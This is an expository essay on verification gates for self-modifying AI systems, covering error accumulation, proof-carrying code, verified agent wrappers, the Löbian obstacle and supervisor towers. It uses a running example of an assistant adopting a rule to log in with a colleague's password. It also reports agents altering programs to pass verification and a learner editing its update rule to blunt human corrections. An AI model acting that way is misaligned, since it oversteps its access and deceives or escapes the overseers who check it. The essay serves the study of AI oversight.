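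In the 2026 verification competition, too, many violations were easy to find, while proving that none existed more often took sophisticated methods. SuperSimple, an entry that deliberately uses only basic methods, found 1,007 violations to the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs to the winner's 1,982. Ladner and colleagues also report a larger trial of 60,000 checks on six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per check. About 5% of the checks ran out of time, ranging from 1.3% to 14.3% depending on the classifier, although developers had trained all six to be easy to verify.

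Young rejects the appeal to typical cases because an adversary will look for the worst ones. This is a good objection to a gate that accepts any change it can't check in time. A gate that rejects those changes, or requires the proposer to supply a proof, stays sound, but it also rejects good changes whose safety takes too long to establish.

How many changes a gate with a time limit rejects depends partly on how the assistant writes them. Relusplitter, a tool that supplied some of the competition's problems, rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same function but is harder to verify. It alters neurons that were always on or always off so that the verifier has to consider both cases. A self-modifying system could do the same by accident, and the gate might then run out of time and reject a version that behaves exactly like the one it had already approved.

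## Gates that estimate safety and gates that prove it

A gate that can't check a change completely in the time available can estimate how likely the change is to do harm, and accept it if the risk looks small. Alternatively, it can require a proof of safety and reject any change without one. Estimating takes less work and usually lets more good changes through, but a self-modifying system keeps proposing changes, so a gate that estimates has many chances to be wrong.

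### How small errors add up

A gate's false acceptance rate is the fraction of harmful changes that it accepts. Suppose this rate is 1%, and Maria's assistant proposes ten changes a day, one of them harmful. After 300 days the gate has judged 300 harmful changes. If its errors are independent, the probability that it has accepted at least one is

$$1-(1-0.01)^{300}\approx 0.95.$$

On average it has accepted three. Some agent loops use significance tests as gates, and those tests' error rates add up in the same way.

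A gate's errors aren't always independent. If the gate always gives the same verdict on the same text, the assistant can't get a rejected rule through by resubmitting it unchanged. But an assistant that keeps rewording the rule until it passes may succeed far more than 1% of the time.

The total risk stays small if the gate becomes stricter quickly enough. If the gate accepts the $n$-th harmful change with probability $0.01/n^2$, these probabilities add up to about 0.016 over an endless series, so the gate has a better than 98% chance of never accepting a harmful change. If the probability falls only as $0.01/n$, the sum grows without limit, and a gate whose errors are independent is certain to accept a harmful change eventually.

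### Finite risk and endless improvement

A stricter gate also rejects more good changes. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether a gate can keep its total risk finite and still accept improvements for ever. Let $\delta_n$ be the false acceptance rate at step $n$, and let $\text{TPR}_n$, the true positive rate, be the fraction of safe changes that the gate accepts at that step. Scrivens requires

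$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\delta_n<\infty \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\text{TPR}_n=\infty.$$

Under the condition on $\delta_n$, the gate has a positive chance of never accepting a harmful change. The condition on $\text{TPR}_n$ rules out a gate that becomes so strict that it eventually stops accepting changes.

The two rates are linked if the gate judges changes by features that safe and harmful changes share, such as their length or the tools they mention. Let $P^+$ and $P^-$ be the distributions of these features among safe and harmful changes, and let $A$ be the set of feature values that the gate accepts. Scrivens assumes that any set of values with no chance of occurring among harmful changes also has no chance of occurring among safe ones. Hölder's inequality, a standard result about integrals, then gives, for any $\alpha>1$,

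$$\text{TPR}=\int_A \frac{dP^+}{dP^-}\,dP^- \;\le\; \left(\int \Big(\frac{dP^+}{dP^-}\Big)^{\alpha} dP^-\right)^{1/\alpha} P^-(A)^{1-1/\alpha}.$$

The first factor is a constant $C$ that measures how much the two distributions differ, and $P^-(A)$ is the false acceptance rate. With $\beta = 1-1/\alpha$, the bound is

$$\text{TPR}_n \le C\,\delta_n^{\beta}.$$

For example, suppose the gate computes a score for each change. The scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for harmful changes and on 1 for safe ones. With $\alpha=3$, the bound is $\text{TPR}\le 2.72\,\delta^{2/3}$. A gate that accepts 1% of harmful changes can therefore accept at most 12.6% of safe ones, and the best possible gate accepts 9.2%. If the false acceptance rate falls as $0.01/n^2$, the upper limits on $\text{TPR}_n$ add up to 0.45, so the gate would on average accept fewer than one change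 even if every proposal from then on were safe.

Scrivens proves that the same thing happens whenever $\delta_n$ falls at least as fast as $c/n^p$ for some $p>1$, provided that $C$ is finite for a large enough $\alpha$. The proof does not cover risks that fall more slowly but still have a finite sum, such as $\delta_n = 1/(n \ln^2 n)$, and Scrivens acknowledges that a gate might then meet both conditions. With the bell curves above, the best gate meets both because its acceptances of safe changes add up to infinity. So the impossibility result applies only if the designer chooses to reduce the risk quickly.

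### Eighty-seven changes in a million

Scrivens considers another theorem more useful in practice, because it covers a fixed number of proposals and every way of spreading the risk among them. Suppose the gate will judge a million proposals, and its false acceptance rates may add up to at most 1. The best gate divides this total evenly, so it may accept one harmful change in a million. On the bell curves one unit apart, it must reject every change that scores below 4.75. A safe change has about a 0.000087 chance of scoring higher, so the gate accepts at most 87 safe changes out of a million.

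In general, for $N$ proposals, a risk budget $B$ and a distance $\Delta$ between the centres of the curves, the most the gate can accept is

$$U^* = N\cdot\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(B/N)+\Delta\big),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below $z$. The answer depends enormously on $\Delta$, which Scrivens calls the separation:

| Separation | Safe changes accepted out of a million, at most |
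|---|---|
| 0.09 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 87 |
| 3 | about 40,000 |
| 5 | about 597,000 |

Scrivens compares the 87 safe changes with about 500,000 for a gate that proves safety. The larger figure assumes that the proving gate accepts half of all safe changes. In two tests of such a gate, Scrivens found rates of 35% and 29%, which would give about 352,000 and 286,000. The 87 is also doubtful, because the number of changes an estimating gate accepts depends on how well the features separate safe changes from harmful ones. Scrivens reports separations of only 0.059 to 0.091 in three systems, where an estimating gate would accept fewer than two safe changes in a million. In a system with a separation of five standard deviations, the estimating gate would accept more than the proving gate.

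Both figures also assume that all one million proposals are safe, while the risk budget assumes they are all harmful. If half the proposals were harmful, the estimating gate would accept about 44 safe changes and an average of 0.5 harmful ones. A safe change may not be an improvement, so the number of useful changes would be smaller still.

### A ball around a safe version

Scrivens's proving gate starts from an already verified version of the system, with parameters $\theta_0$ and a safety margin $m$. For example, a robot arm might always stay at least $m=10$ centimetres from any obstacle. Suppose engineers have also proved that the arm's path moves by at most $L=50$ centimetres per unit of change in the parameters. Any version within a distance $r=m/L=0.2$ of $\theta_0$ is then safe, and the gate accepts exactly those versions.

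Like an estimating gate, this proving gate computes one number for each change and compares it with a threshold. The limit doesn't apply to it because no harmful version lies inside the ball, so the overlap that Scrivens assumes for estimating gates is absent. The proving gate also uses every parameter, while Scrivens's estimating gates use only a few features. The difference between 87 and 500,000 therefore comes from the information available to the gate about a change. An estimating gate could do as well if it received the distance from $\theta_0$ and a proven safe radius.

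All accepted versions lie in the same small ball around a verified centre. The condition of endless improvement depends on how many changes the gate accepts, not on how far they move the system. Before the system can move outside the ball, somebody has to verify a new centre.

Scrivens tried the ball gate on GPT-2, varying only 147,456 added weights. A version counted as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, stayed below twice the trained model's value of 16.3. All 50 versions sampled inside the ball were safe, and eight of 100 outside it were unsafe.

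This guarantee depends on $L$, which Scrivens estimated rather than proved, using 100 random directions and a safety factor of five. In a space with 147,456 dimensions, 100 directions can easily miss a steep one. The estimate of 0.168 would give a radius of about 97, but Scrivens capped the radius at 2.53. The ball that passed the test had a radius 38 times smaller than the formula allowed, so passing is only weak evidence that the estimate of $L$ was right. Fifty clean samples are also consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6%, by the same calculation as for a clean probation.

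Scrivens also calculated limits on $L$ without sampling. These limits allow about 3.5 training steps before GPT-2 leaves the ball, and about 2.3 for a model with seven billion parameters. For much smaller systems, with up to 17,408 parameters, Scrivens reports a guarantee that does not depend on estimates.

A ball does not help with the rule file of Maria's assistant. A one-word edit can switch on exceptions, so keeping edits small does not ensure that the behaviour stays close to what it was.

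### When acceptance isn't final

In Scrivens's model, a bad acceptance counts once, whether the supervisor reverts the change the next day or never notices it. With rollback, the time that bad changes spend in force is often a better measure. If a harmful change accepted at step $n$ would stay in force for an average time $D_n$, the expected exposure is approximately

$$\sum_n \delta_n D_n.$$

Suppose the assistant makes one harmful proposal a week for 300 weeks, and the gate accepts 1% of them. Without rollback, at least one bad change is in force for an average of about 206 of the 300 weeks. If the supervisor finds and reverts each bad change after two weeks, the three changes the gate is expected to accept are in force for a total of about six weeks.

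This is a large gain, since exposure takes up only about 2% of the time instead of almost all of it. But it doesn't satisfy Scrivens's condition of finite risk, because exposure still grows without limit over an endless series. The delay also depends on how often the fault causes a violation. At 200 tasks a week, a rule that causes a forbidden login once in 5,000 tasks runs for 25 weeks on average before the first violation. Three such rules could total 75 weeks of exposure.

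For some requirements, the number of bad changes the supervisor accepts still matters more than how long they stay in place. If the supervisor reverts a rule only after seeing a forbidden login, three bad rules lead to at least three forbidden logins, however quickly it restores the old version.

### A validation test with a capacity limit

Errors don't have to add up with every new change. In *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) study a learner that can enlarge the family of models it chooses from. They measure a family's capacity by its VC dimension, the size of the largest set of examples that its models can label in every possible yes-or-no pattern. A high-capacity family can fit almost any data, including noise, so a good fit is weak evidence that a model will do well on new cases.

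A learner may be guaranteed to learn well from a limited number of examples, whatever their source. A self-modifying learner provably keeps this guarantee exactly when a single fixed limit applies to the capacity of every family of hypotheses it can reach.

Their two-gate policy enforces such a limit. It accepts a change only if the new model belongs to a family whose capacity is at most $K$, and if the model's error on a separate validation set falls by at least $2\varepsilon+\tau$. The designer fixes the family and the thresholds before looking at the validation set. The number $\varepsilon$ is large enough that, with a probability of say 95%, the validation error $\hat R$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the true error $R$ for every model in the family at once. Then

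$$R(\text{new}) \le \hat R(\text{new})+\varepsilon \le \hat R(\text{old})-\varepsilon-\tau \le R(\text{old})-\tau.$$

Every accepted change therefore reduces the true error by at least $\tau$. The 5% chance that the validation set is unrepresentative applies to the whole series, so it is the same for 300 changes as for one.

The policy needs a lot of data. Ignoring a constant factor, $\varepsilon$ is about $\sqrt{(K+\ln 20)/n}$ for $n$ validation examples. With a capacity $K$ of 100 and 10,000 examples, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.1, so the measured error would have to fall by more than 20 percentage points. With a million examples, a fall of slightly more than two points would be enough.

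The policy can also accept only a limited number of changes. If the true error starts at 40%, the best model in the family has an error of 30%, and $\tau$ is one percentage point, the policy can accept at most ten. It therefore fails Scrivens's condition of endless improvement unless the designer raises the capacity limit as new data arrive, which Wang and colleagues recommend.

In one experiment by Wang and colleagues, the two-gate policy accepted a few early changes and then stopped, with a test loss of 0.350. A policy that kept enlarging its family of models ended with a loss of 0.409. In another experiment, they limited the total size of the training steps, and the gap between training and test loss stayed smaller than without the limit. Both results support limits on growth, but the comparisons are with alternatives that Wang and colleagues themselves call destructive.

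The policy protects average accuracy, and only if new cases come from the same source as the validation set. It may not prevent rare violations of a requirement. For example, a rule that cuts the assistant's mistakes from 10% to 5% of tasks, but causes a forbidden login once in 5,000 tasks, still lowers the average error by almost five percentage points. With enough validation data, the policy would accept that rule.

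### Proofs that arrive with the change

A gate can avoid judging probabilities by making the proposer prove that the change is safe. George Necula described this arrangement in 1997 and called it proof-carrying code. The computer that will run a program publishes a safety policy, and the supplier sends the program with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. The receiving computer works out from the program which statement needs proving, then checks each step of the proof, so the check doesn't depend on trusting the supplier. If someone alters the program on the way, the computer rejects the proof unless it also proves the altered program safe.

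Checking a proof can be much quicker than finding one. The earlier rule lets the assistant use any password it finds if a complicated condition $F$ holds, and a supervisor might need thousands of years to try every combination of facts. But if $F$ requires a message both to come from a colleague and not to come from one, a proposer that knows this can prove in one line that $F$ never holds. If no short proof exists, or the proposer can't find one, the gate rejects the change.

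To change the assistant's login routine, the proposer would have to prove that the new code preserves the invariant that every login comes from Maria's password store. A proposal to search the mailbox for logins would fail, because some logins would then come from the mailbox.

If the checker is sound and the requirement is stated correctly, the false acceptance rate is zero, so 300 harmful proposals are no more dangerous than one. But a mistake in the checker or the requirement can let harmful changes through. A 1% chance that the requirement leaves out an important case doesn't grow with each proposal, but if it does leave one out, every harmful change that exploits the omission will pass.

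### Proofs around a language model

It's hard to prove anything about what a language model will output. Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEVerA*, avoid the problem by proving facts about the program around the model. A planner, which is itself a language model, writes an agent program in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The planner must wrap every call to a model in three parts:

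- a contract, which states a condition that each answer must satisfy and that a computer can check on the answer itself;
- a loop that asks the model up to five times and tells it which part of the contract a rejected answer broke;
- a fallback, a piece of ordinary code that supplies an answer if all five attempts fail.

The verifier proves that the fallback always satisfies the contract. It then proves that the whole program meets the user's requirement for every valid input, assuming only that the contracts hold. If a proof fails, the planner receives the error and tries again. Banerjee and colleagues choose among the verified programs by their scores on training tasks. Unlike in Necula's arrangement, the verifier builds most of the proof itself, with the planner supplying hints in the program.

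In Maria's case, a model might choose which login to use for a site. The contract would require the login to be in Maria's password store, and the fallback would be to ask her. Even if the model chose Tom's password every time, the assistant would never use it. The verifier would still have to show that the rest of the program had no other way to log in.

The proof does not depend on the model's weights, so it stays valid after any amount of further training. A supervisor can let the weights change freely as long as the program around them stays the same. Banerjee and colleagues trained the model inside a verified program that wrote formulas for school mathematics problems. Accuracy on the test problems rose from 53.2% to 66.0%, with no violations of the contract.

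They also tried the method on simulated customer-service conversations, in which an agent must follow rules about refunds and bookings. A small language model working alone broke the rules in 76% of conversations about shopping and 68% of those about flights. Agents that the planner wrote without seeing the rules broke them in 10% and 26%, respectively, and the verified agents broke them in none.

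The verified agents also completed more requests than the unconstrained ones, 52.6% against 44.7% for flights. Banerjee and colleagues had only 38 flight conversations left for testing after setting aside examples for training and for the planner, so this is a difference of three conversations, 20 against 17. Agent-C, an existing system that checks every action against the rules while the agent runs, also had no violations but completed fewer of the flight requests, 39.4%.

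In another experiment, agents had to add annotations to programs so that Dafny could verify them. Some agents raised their scores by altering the programs. On one set of problems, 76.8% of the versions Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced on its own passed verification, but only 73.7% both passed and left the original program intact. With a contract that forbade altering the program, that figure rose to 97.0%.

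These tests found no violations partly because the same checkers define the requirement, filter the answers and count the violations. Banerjee and colleagues trust the user to write the right requirement and to describe the library functions correctly. They also trust the tool that translates the verified program from Dafny into Python before it runs.

### Checking the checker

A faulty checker may approve everything. Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, guards against this by testing the checker on designs it should reject. In Soni's system, an action can reach the outside world only with a single-use token that a control layer issues for that action. The checker verifies this rule in all 291 reachable states of a simplified model. Soni then deliberately breaks the model, for instance by allowing an action without a token, and confirms that the checker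 finds the violation.

A proof about a model with 291 states covers the running software only if the two behave alike. Soni therefore replays records of the software's actions through the model, and a record that the model can't reproduce blocks the release. The model accepted a million synthetic records of legal behavior and rejected one record in which an action bypassed the control layer. These are Soni's tests of Soni's own system. Passing them makes a mismatch less likely but doesn't rule one out.

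### Tampering and limited horizons

A proof about the original system may not help if somebody replaces parts of it. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) considers a corrigible agent, meaning one that accepts correction and lets people shut it down. The agent has five separate goals, in order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. Nayebi weights them so that a gain on the task can't make up for a failure on a more important goal.

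Nayebi proves an upper limit on the probability of failure that holds even if the agent has learned these goals with small errors. But the limit multiplies the error by a factor that grows with the number of steps. If each step counts 1% less than the one before, this factor is about 1,900 for 300 steps and 2.3 million for 1,000, so the limit guarantees nothing over a long run unless the errors are tiny.

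If an attacker can rewrite the agent in any way, no procedure can always determine whether the new version will ever violate corrigibility. The proof again uses an agent that misbehaves if and only if some program halts. Nayebi concludes that overseers have to restrict agents to a class for which the question is decidable, accept statistical guarantees, or rely on several layers of detection and response. Nayebi thinks people are unlikely to accept restrictions on agents, but the verified programs of Banerjee and colleagues are one such restriction, and in their tests it didn't make the agents less useful.

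The overseer can check for violations if it asks only about a fixed number of steps. Nayebi states that a randomized algorithm can then quickly decide, with a small chance of error, whether the probability of a violation is zero. A developer could also prove the answer to an auditor without revealing the model's weights.

The claim about speed is too strong as stated. Suppose an agent randomly sets each of 60 facts to true or false, and misbehaves only if those values make a certain formula true. Its probability of misbehaving is zero exactly when no combination of values makes the formula true. A quick test for every such agent would therefore also solve this problem, known as SAT, quickly, which hardly any computer scientist thinks is possible. An overseer who samples runs can establish only an upper limit on the violation rate, as with a probation period without violations. That limit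 is an estimate, and it covers only the steps in the sample.

### The price of a proof

A gate that requires proof rejects safe changes whenever the proof is missing. In Scrivens's GPT-2 test, the ball gate would have rejected about 65% of safe changes. Banerjee and colleagues tested agents on 35 tasks that involved recovering a formula from noisy data within known limits, and found a verified program for 33 of them but none for the other two. Their agents for flight requests fell back on the ordinary code in 21.6% of cases, which on its own completed only about 5% of requests.

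Somebody also has to state the requirement formally. "Never use another person's credentials" might become "never submit a password that is not in Maria's store". But suppose Tom forwards Maria an email with a link that logs the reader into his account. If the assistant follows the link, it submits no password, so the proof is still correct, but the assistant is acting as Tom. Forbidding all links would prevent this, but it would also stop the assistant from opening receipts that hotels send as links.

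Many useful qualities, such as tact in a reminder, have no formal definition. Banerjee and colleagues' design therefore uses proof only for the requirements that every version must meet, and measured scores for everything else. A wrong estimate can then make Maria's assistant clumsier, but it can't make the assistant break a proven requirement.

That division works only while the assistant cannot change the checker or its rules of proof. If a change replaces the checker, the supervisor needs a reason to trust the new checker's proofs.

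## When the system must reason about its own successor

Suppose that Maria's assistant runs its own gate and accepts a change only if it has a proof that the change is safe. It then proposes to replace its proof checker with a faster one. The new checker will approve changes that nobody has thought of yet, so the assistant can't examine them one by one and has to base its trust on how the new checker reasons. A theorem of logic makes this hard even when both checkers use the same axioms and rules.

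### The Gödel machine

The success-story algorithm, which Schmidhuber developed with Zhao and Wiering, lets a change take effect and undoes it if rewards fall. His later Gödel machine, presented in *Gödel Machines* (2003), does all its checking beforehand and rewrites itself only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful.

Its initial software has two parts, a program that acts in the world and a proof searcher. Built-in axioms describe the hardware, the initial software, whatever is known about the environment, and the goal. The goal, or utility, is typically the expected sum of the rewards $r$ from the present step $t$ to the end of the machine's life $T$:

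$$u = E\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\right].$$

The searcher generates candidate rewriting programs together with proofs. It runs a candidate once it has proved what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

$$u(\text{run the candidate now}) > u(\text{keep searching}).$$

For example, a machine that takes 10 seconds to process a receipt might find a way to do it in 5 seconds, but need 1,000 seconds to rewrite itself. With $L$ seconds of life left, it would process $L/10$ receipts without the rewrite and $(L-1000)/5$ with it, so the rewrite lets it process more receipts if $L$ is more than 2,000. To prove the target theorem, the machine must also show that running the rewrite now is better than continuing to search. If it would soon find a much better rewrite, running the present one might be a mistake, and then the machine couldn't prove the theorem. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite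 the machine carries out is the best available one, given its axioms, its goal and its way of searching.

A Gödel machine ignores any improvement it can't prove useful. Schmidhuber concedes that one can construct environments in which it never proves that any change is useful. He also considers the infinite classes of functions in Rice's theorem irrelevant to a machine that will encounter only a limited number of events in its lifetime.

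The proofs protect only the goal, so, as with the success-story algorithm, a machine rewarded for the number of reports it filed might adopt the rule about searching Maria's mailbox.

A rewrite can also replace the proof searcher. *2006* (2007), an overview of AI research that summarises the design, adds that a rewrite can be optimal even if it destroys the searcher. In Schmidhuber's example of an easy proof, a machine that can earn the maximum reward by pressing a lever forever can quickly prove that it should stop everything else, including its proof search, and press the lever.

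A machine that turns into a lever-presser makes no further rewrites, so it doesn't have to rely on later proofs, but most useful rewrites would leave a proof searcher running. Schmidhuber argues that a proof of a target theorem automatically covers all the later rewrites that the present one affects, so the machine needs no separate layer to supervise its rewriting. But to find such a proof, the machine may have to reason about rewrites that its successor will accept because of proofs that haven't been found yet. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem also assumes that the axioms are consistent (they never prove both a statement and its opposite), which the machine can't prove for itself.

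### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

Let $T$ be a theory, which is a set of axioms and rules of proof. Suppose $T$ includes basic arithmetic and a computer can list its axioms. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 how to encode proofs as numbers, so that such a theory can express statements about its own proofs. Write $\Box\varphi$ for the statement that $T$ proves $\varphi$. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if $T$ is consistent, then $T$ doesn't prove its own consistency.

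Martin Löb extended this in 1955. Löb's theorem concerns statements of the form $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$, which means "if $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true":

$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } \Box\varphi \to \varphi, \text{ then } T \text{ proves } \varphi.$$

So $T$ can vouch for its own proofs of $\varphi$ only when it already proves $\varphi$ anyway. The theorem follows from Gödel's in a few steps:

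1. Suppose that $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$. Form a larger theory by adding "$\varphi$ is false" to the axioms of $T$.
2. The larger theory proves that $T$ doesn't prove $\varphi$, because otherwise $\varphi$ would be true.
3. $T$ fails to prove $\varphi$ exactly when adding "$\varphi$ is false" causes no contradiction. The larger theory therefore proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, a theory that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. So "$\varphi$ is false" contradicts $T$, which means that $T$ proves $\varphi$.

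### The Löbian obstacle

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) applied this to systems that approve their own successors. A tiling agent is one that would approve building agents very similar to itself, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

Let $S(b)$ mean that action $b$ is safe, and suppose that the assistant and its successor both act only on proofs of safety in $T$. To approve the successor, the assistant might reason as follows:

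1. I need to prove that whatever the successor does will be safe.
2. I can't list its actions in advance. I know only that if it does $b$, it has found a proof of $S(b)$, so $\Box S(b)$ is true.
3. To get from there to $S(b)$, I need $\Box S(b) \to S(b)$ for every action $b$ that the successor might take.

By Löb's theorem, $T$ proves the statement in step 3 for an action $b$ only if it also proves $S(b)$. If $T$ proved that statement for every action, it would also prove every action safe, including logging in as Tom, and the gate would accept everything. If $T$ proves only true statements, it can't prove the statement in step 3 for every action, so the assistant has to reject a successor that is as careful as itself.

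Adding the missing step as an axiom doesn't help. Suppose a designer gives the assistant a theory with an axiom that everything the theory itself proves is true. Löb's theorem applies to this theory too, so the theory proves every statement, true or false.

The obstacle depends on step 2. As LessWrong's *tiling agents* explains, trust between agents with the same axioms would come from proving that the successor's conclusions will be true. A different proof may not need to mention those conclusions. For example, if the successor keeps the invariant that every login comes from Maria's password store, it will never use Tom's password, whatever it proves or believes. The assistant can establish this from the code without trusting any proof the successor might find.

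The old checker could also stay in place and recheck every proof before the successor acts on it, but the assistant would then gain nothing from the new checker's speed. *Gödel, Löb, and self-referential AI*, a set of lecture notes, similarly states that an agent has to reprove essentially everything from scratch unless it has some way around the obstacle.

### Weaker successors and shorter proofs

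A system can avoid the obstacle by using a stronger theory than its successor's. Let $T_0 = T$, and for each $k$, let $T_{k+1}$ be $T_k$ plus axioms stating that whatever $T_k$ proves is true. Löb's theorem doesn't interfere, because the added axioms are about proofs in $T_k$, not proofs in $T_{k+1}$. If $T$ proves only true statements, so does every theory in the sequence.

An assistant that uses $T_{52}$ can therefore approve a successor that uses $T_{51}$, which can approve one that uses $T_{50}$, and so on. If the assistant replaces its checker once a week, it reaches $T_0$ after a year and can't approve another replacement. Starting with a higher-numbered theory only delays this. Each successor can also prove less than the one before, even though the system is supposed to be improving itself.

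Another way out is to limit the length of the proofs. For any fixed number $k$, $T$ can prove that if $\varphi$ has a proof of at most $k$ symbols, then $\varphi$ is true. It can do this by checking every string of up to $k$ symbols. If one of them is a proof of $\varphi$, $T$ proves $\varphi$ directly, and if none is, $T$ proves there is no such proof. With 50 symbols, however, there are about $10^{170}$ strings of exactly 100 symbols. Shorter arguments may exist, but $T$ still can't generally prove the claim for all $k$ at once, since that would be $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$ again. The lecture notes add that the method fails for deep reasoning, which is where a successor's proofs would be most valuable.

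### Trust in a successor that nobody can predict

The assistant can't generally avoid step 3 by predicting everything its successor will do, because a system that could do that would gain little from building the successor. A useful theory of trust therefore has to allow for successors whose actions the present system can't predict. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits this principle to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. It is called the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. In 2015, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares used "Vingean reflection" for reasoning about a successor without predicting its individual actions. They described partial solutions in simplified models and left the general problem open.

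Later work replaced proof with probability. According to Demski and colleagues, Stuart Armstrong had pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and revising them as a computation continues. The method treats the probabilities as prices in a betting market and guarantees that no gambler who follows an efficient program can win an unlimited amount while risking only a limited amount.

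A logical inductor learns to trust its own later beliefs. Roughly, if it assumes that it will later give a statement a probability above 90%, it gives that statement a probability of about 90% or more now. An agent that reasons this way can rely on a conclusion its successor hasn't reached yet without contradiction, because it claims neither certainty nor proof.

However, these guarantees hold only in the long run. Demski and colleagues note that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. Maria's employer would need to know that the beliefs had become reliable by Monday, but the theory gives no date by which they will be. With probabilistic trust, small errors can also once again add up over many changes.

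Beliefs alone don't determine what an agent will do, so Demski and colleagues study when an agent that maximises expected utility would want to change itself. In their terms, an agent trusts its later self if it wouldn't prefer to modify that later self, given the opportunity. They use updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned the details of its situation.

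In one version of this theory, the agent chooses a complete plan for all situations at once. For every plan that includes a self-modification, another plan produces the same behaviour without one. For example, the assistant could rewrite its login rule so that it always asks Maria, or leave the rule alone and ask her each time. If the outcome depends only on behaviour, both plans are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because an agent that settles everything in advance never has to trust a later decision.

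Another version chooses one action at a time, and such an agent can have good reason to modify itself. Suppose someone asks it twice to press either a red or a green button, and erases its memory of the first choice before the second. It receives \$10 for pressing green twice, \$5 for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, it will press red this time too. It would do better to modify itself to always press green.

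Demski and colleagues prove that this agent doesn't prefer to modify itself under several assumptions. One rules out coordination problems like the one with the buttons. Another is that each self-modification changes only one response and can't cause further modifications. The agent must also estimate the value of its later choice as accurately as if it already knew that choice. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They call their results sketches and regard this last assumption as almost a violation of the Vingean principle.

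Results like these concern what an agent prefers. They don't show that the property it preserves is good, or that the agent will notice when a change damages that property. Maria's assistant added the rule about refused logins to file her report, and using Tom's password may not have been one of its goals.

### Whether an outside supervisor removes the problem

A supervisor outside the system avoids the descending series of theories if it never changes itself. Using $T_1$, it can prove that whatever $T_0$ proves is true, so it can approve any number of successors that act only on proofs in $T_0$. None of them replaces the supervisor, so they can all use $T_0$ instead of ever weaker theories. However, the assistant can never adopt a theory stronger than $T_0$, and people have to trust $T_1$ on other grounds, such as mathematicians' long experience with similar axioms.

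Gumbau Mezquita argues that no number of supervisors can solve the problem. He considers a tower of systems $M_0, M_1, M_2, \dots$ in which each $M_{n+1}$ verifies a safety property of $M_n$. His Theorem 8 assumes that every supervisor is Turing-complete (able to run any program given enough time and memory) and modifies itself in a way that meets the conditions of Theorem 7, his result about the set PRESERVE. He concludes that no algorithm can decide whether a supervisor will remain correct, that adding another supervisor leaves the same question open about the new one, and that no finite tower can certify the system at the bottom.

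He justifies the assumptions by arguing that a supervisor must be at least as expressive as the system it audits. At most, this shows that the supervisor must be Turing-complete, not that it must modify itself. A programming language's interpreter can run any program written in that language without changing itself. A frozen supervisor can't lose a property through self-modification, so Theorem 8 doesn't apply to it.

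The conclusion is too strong even for supervisors that do modify themselves, because undecidability doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs. A finite tower has one supervisor at the top, and somebody may be able to prove that it will stay correct. The proof is short if that supervisor changes itself only by adding entries to a log that never affects its verdicts.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a weaker supervisor would be no better, because it can observe only a limited part of the system's behaviour and some change will do harm outside that part. This limitation applies to supervisors that only run tests, but not to those that check proofs, since a short proof can cover infinitely many inputs.

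Rice's theorem still applies to a frozen supervisor, so if it is sound, it must reject some good changes. It also goes out of date. Suppose the expenses site replaces passwords with passkeys, which are cryptographic keys stored on a device. A supervisor that recognises only passwords will either miss a login with Tom's passkey or block all logins. Maria's IT department then has to update the supervisor and check whether the update preserves what the old version enforced. People might have to do that check once a year and could spend weeks on it, whereas the assistant proposes ten changes a day.

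### Gates that the system can edit

A system that can edit its own gate needs some standard for judging those edits. Koch argues that any definite judgement of a revision holds some criterion fixed during the judgement, although a later revision may change that criterion too. The natural candidate for this criterion is the gate as it stood before the edit.

The old gate can safely accept some new gates without trusting their reasoning. If a new gate applies the old test and then an additional one, it accepts only changes that the old gate would also accept, so it is sound if the old gate was. The assistant can check this from the form of the edit, and Löb's theorem isn't involved. But a gate edited this way can only become stricter. If each of 20 edits makes it reject another tenth of the good changes it still accepted, it ends up accepting only about 12% of the good changes it accepted at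 first. Someone outside the system would have to approve any edit that loosened it.

Letting the gate loosen itself a little at a time is risky. If each gate accepts any replacement that lets through at most 1% more harmful changes than it does, then after 70 replacements the gate could be letting through twice as many as the original. Comparing each new gate with the original would prevent this.

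A system can also weaken oversight without editing the gate. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* describes a learner that receives both task rewards and corrections from people. The learner edits its update rule so that corrections change its behaviour less and less, while it continues to improve at its tasks. The paper suggests that systems may come under pressure to make such edits, even without any hostility towards people, because corrections sometimes reduce reward. A small study with synthetic data illustrates this hypothesis but doesn't establish it for deployed agents.

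A gate that measures only task scores would miss this decline. The paper proposes testing how strongly a system responds to a batch of corrections. Maria's employer could run this test before and after a change by telling a copy of the assistant that a password mailed to Maria isn't necessarily hers, then checking whether it applies the correction to new cases, such as a shared access token.

### When an agent would choose to change itself

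Whether a system has an incentive to weaken its own oversight depends on how it evaluates the future. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models agents that can replace their own policy or utility function at every step. The utility function gives each step a value between 0 and 1, and later steps count for less.

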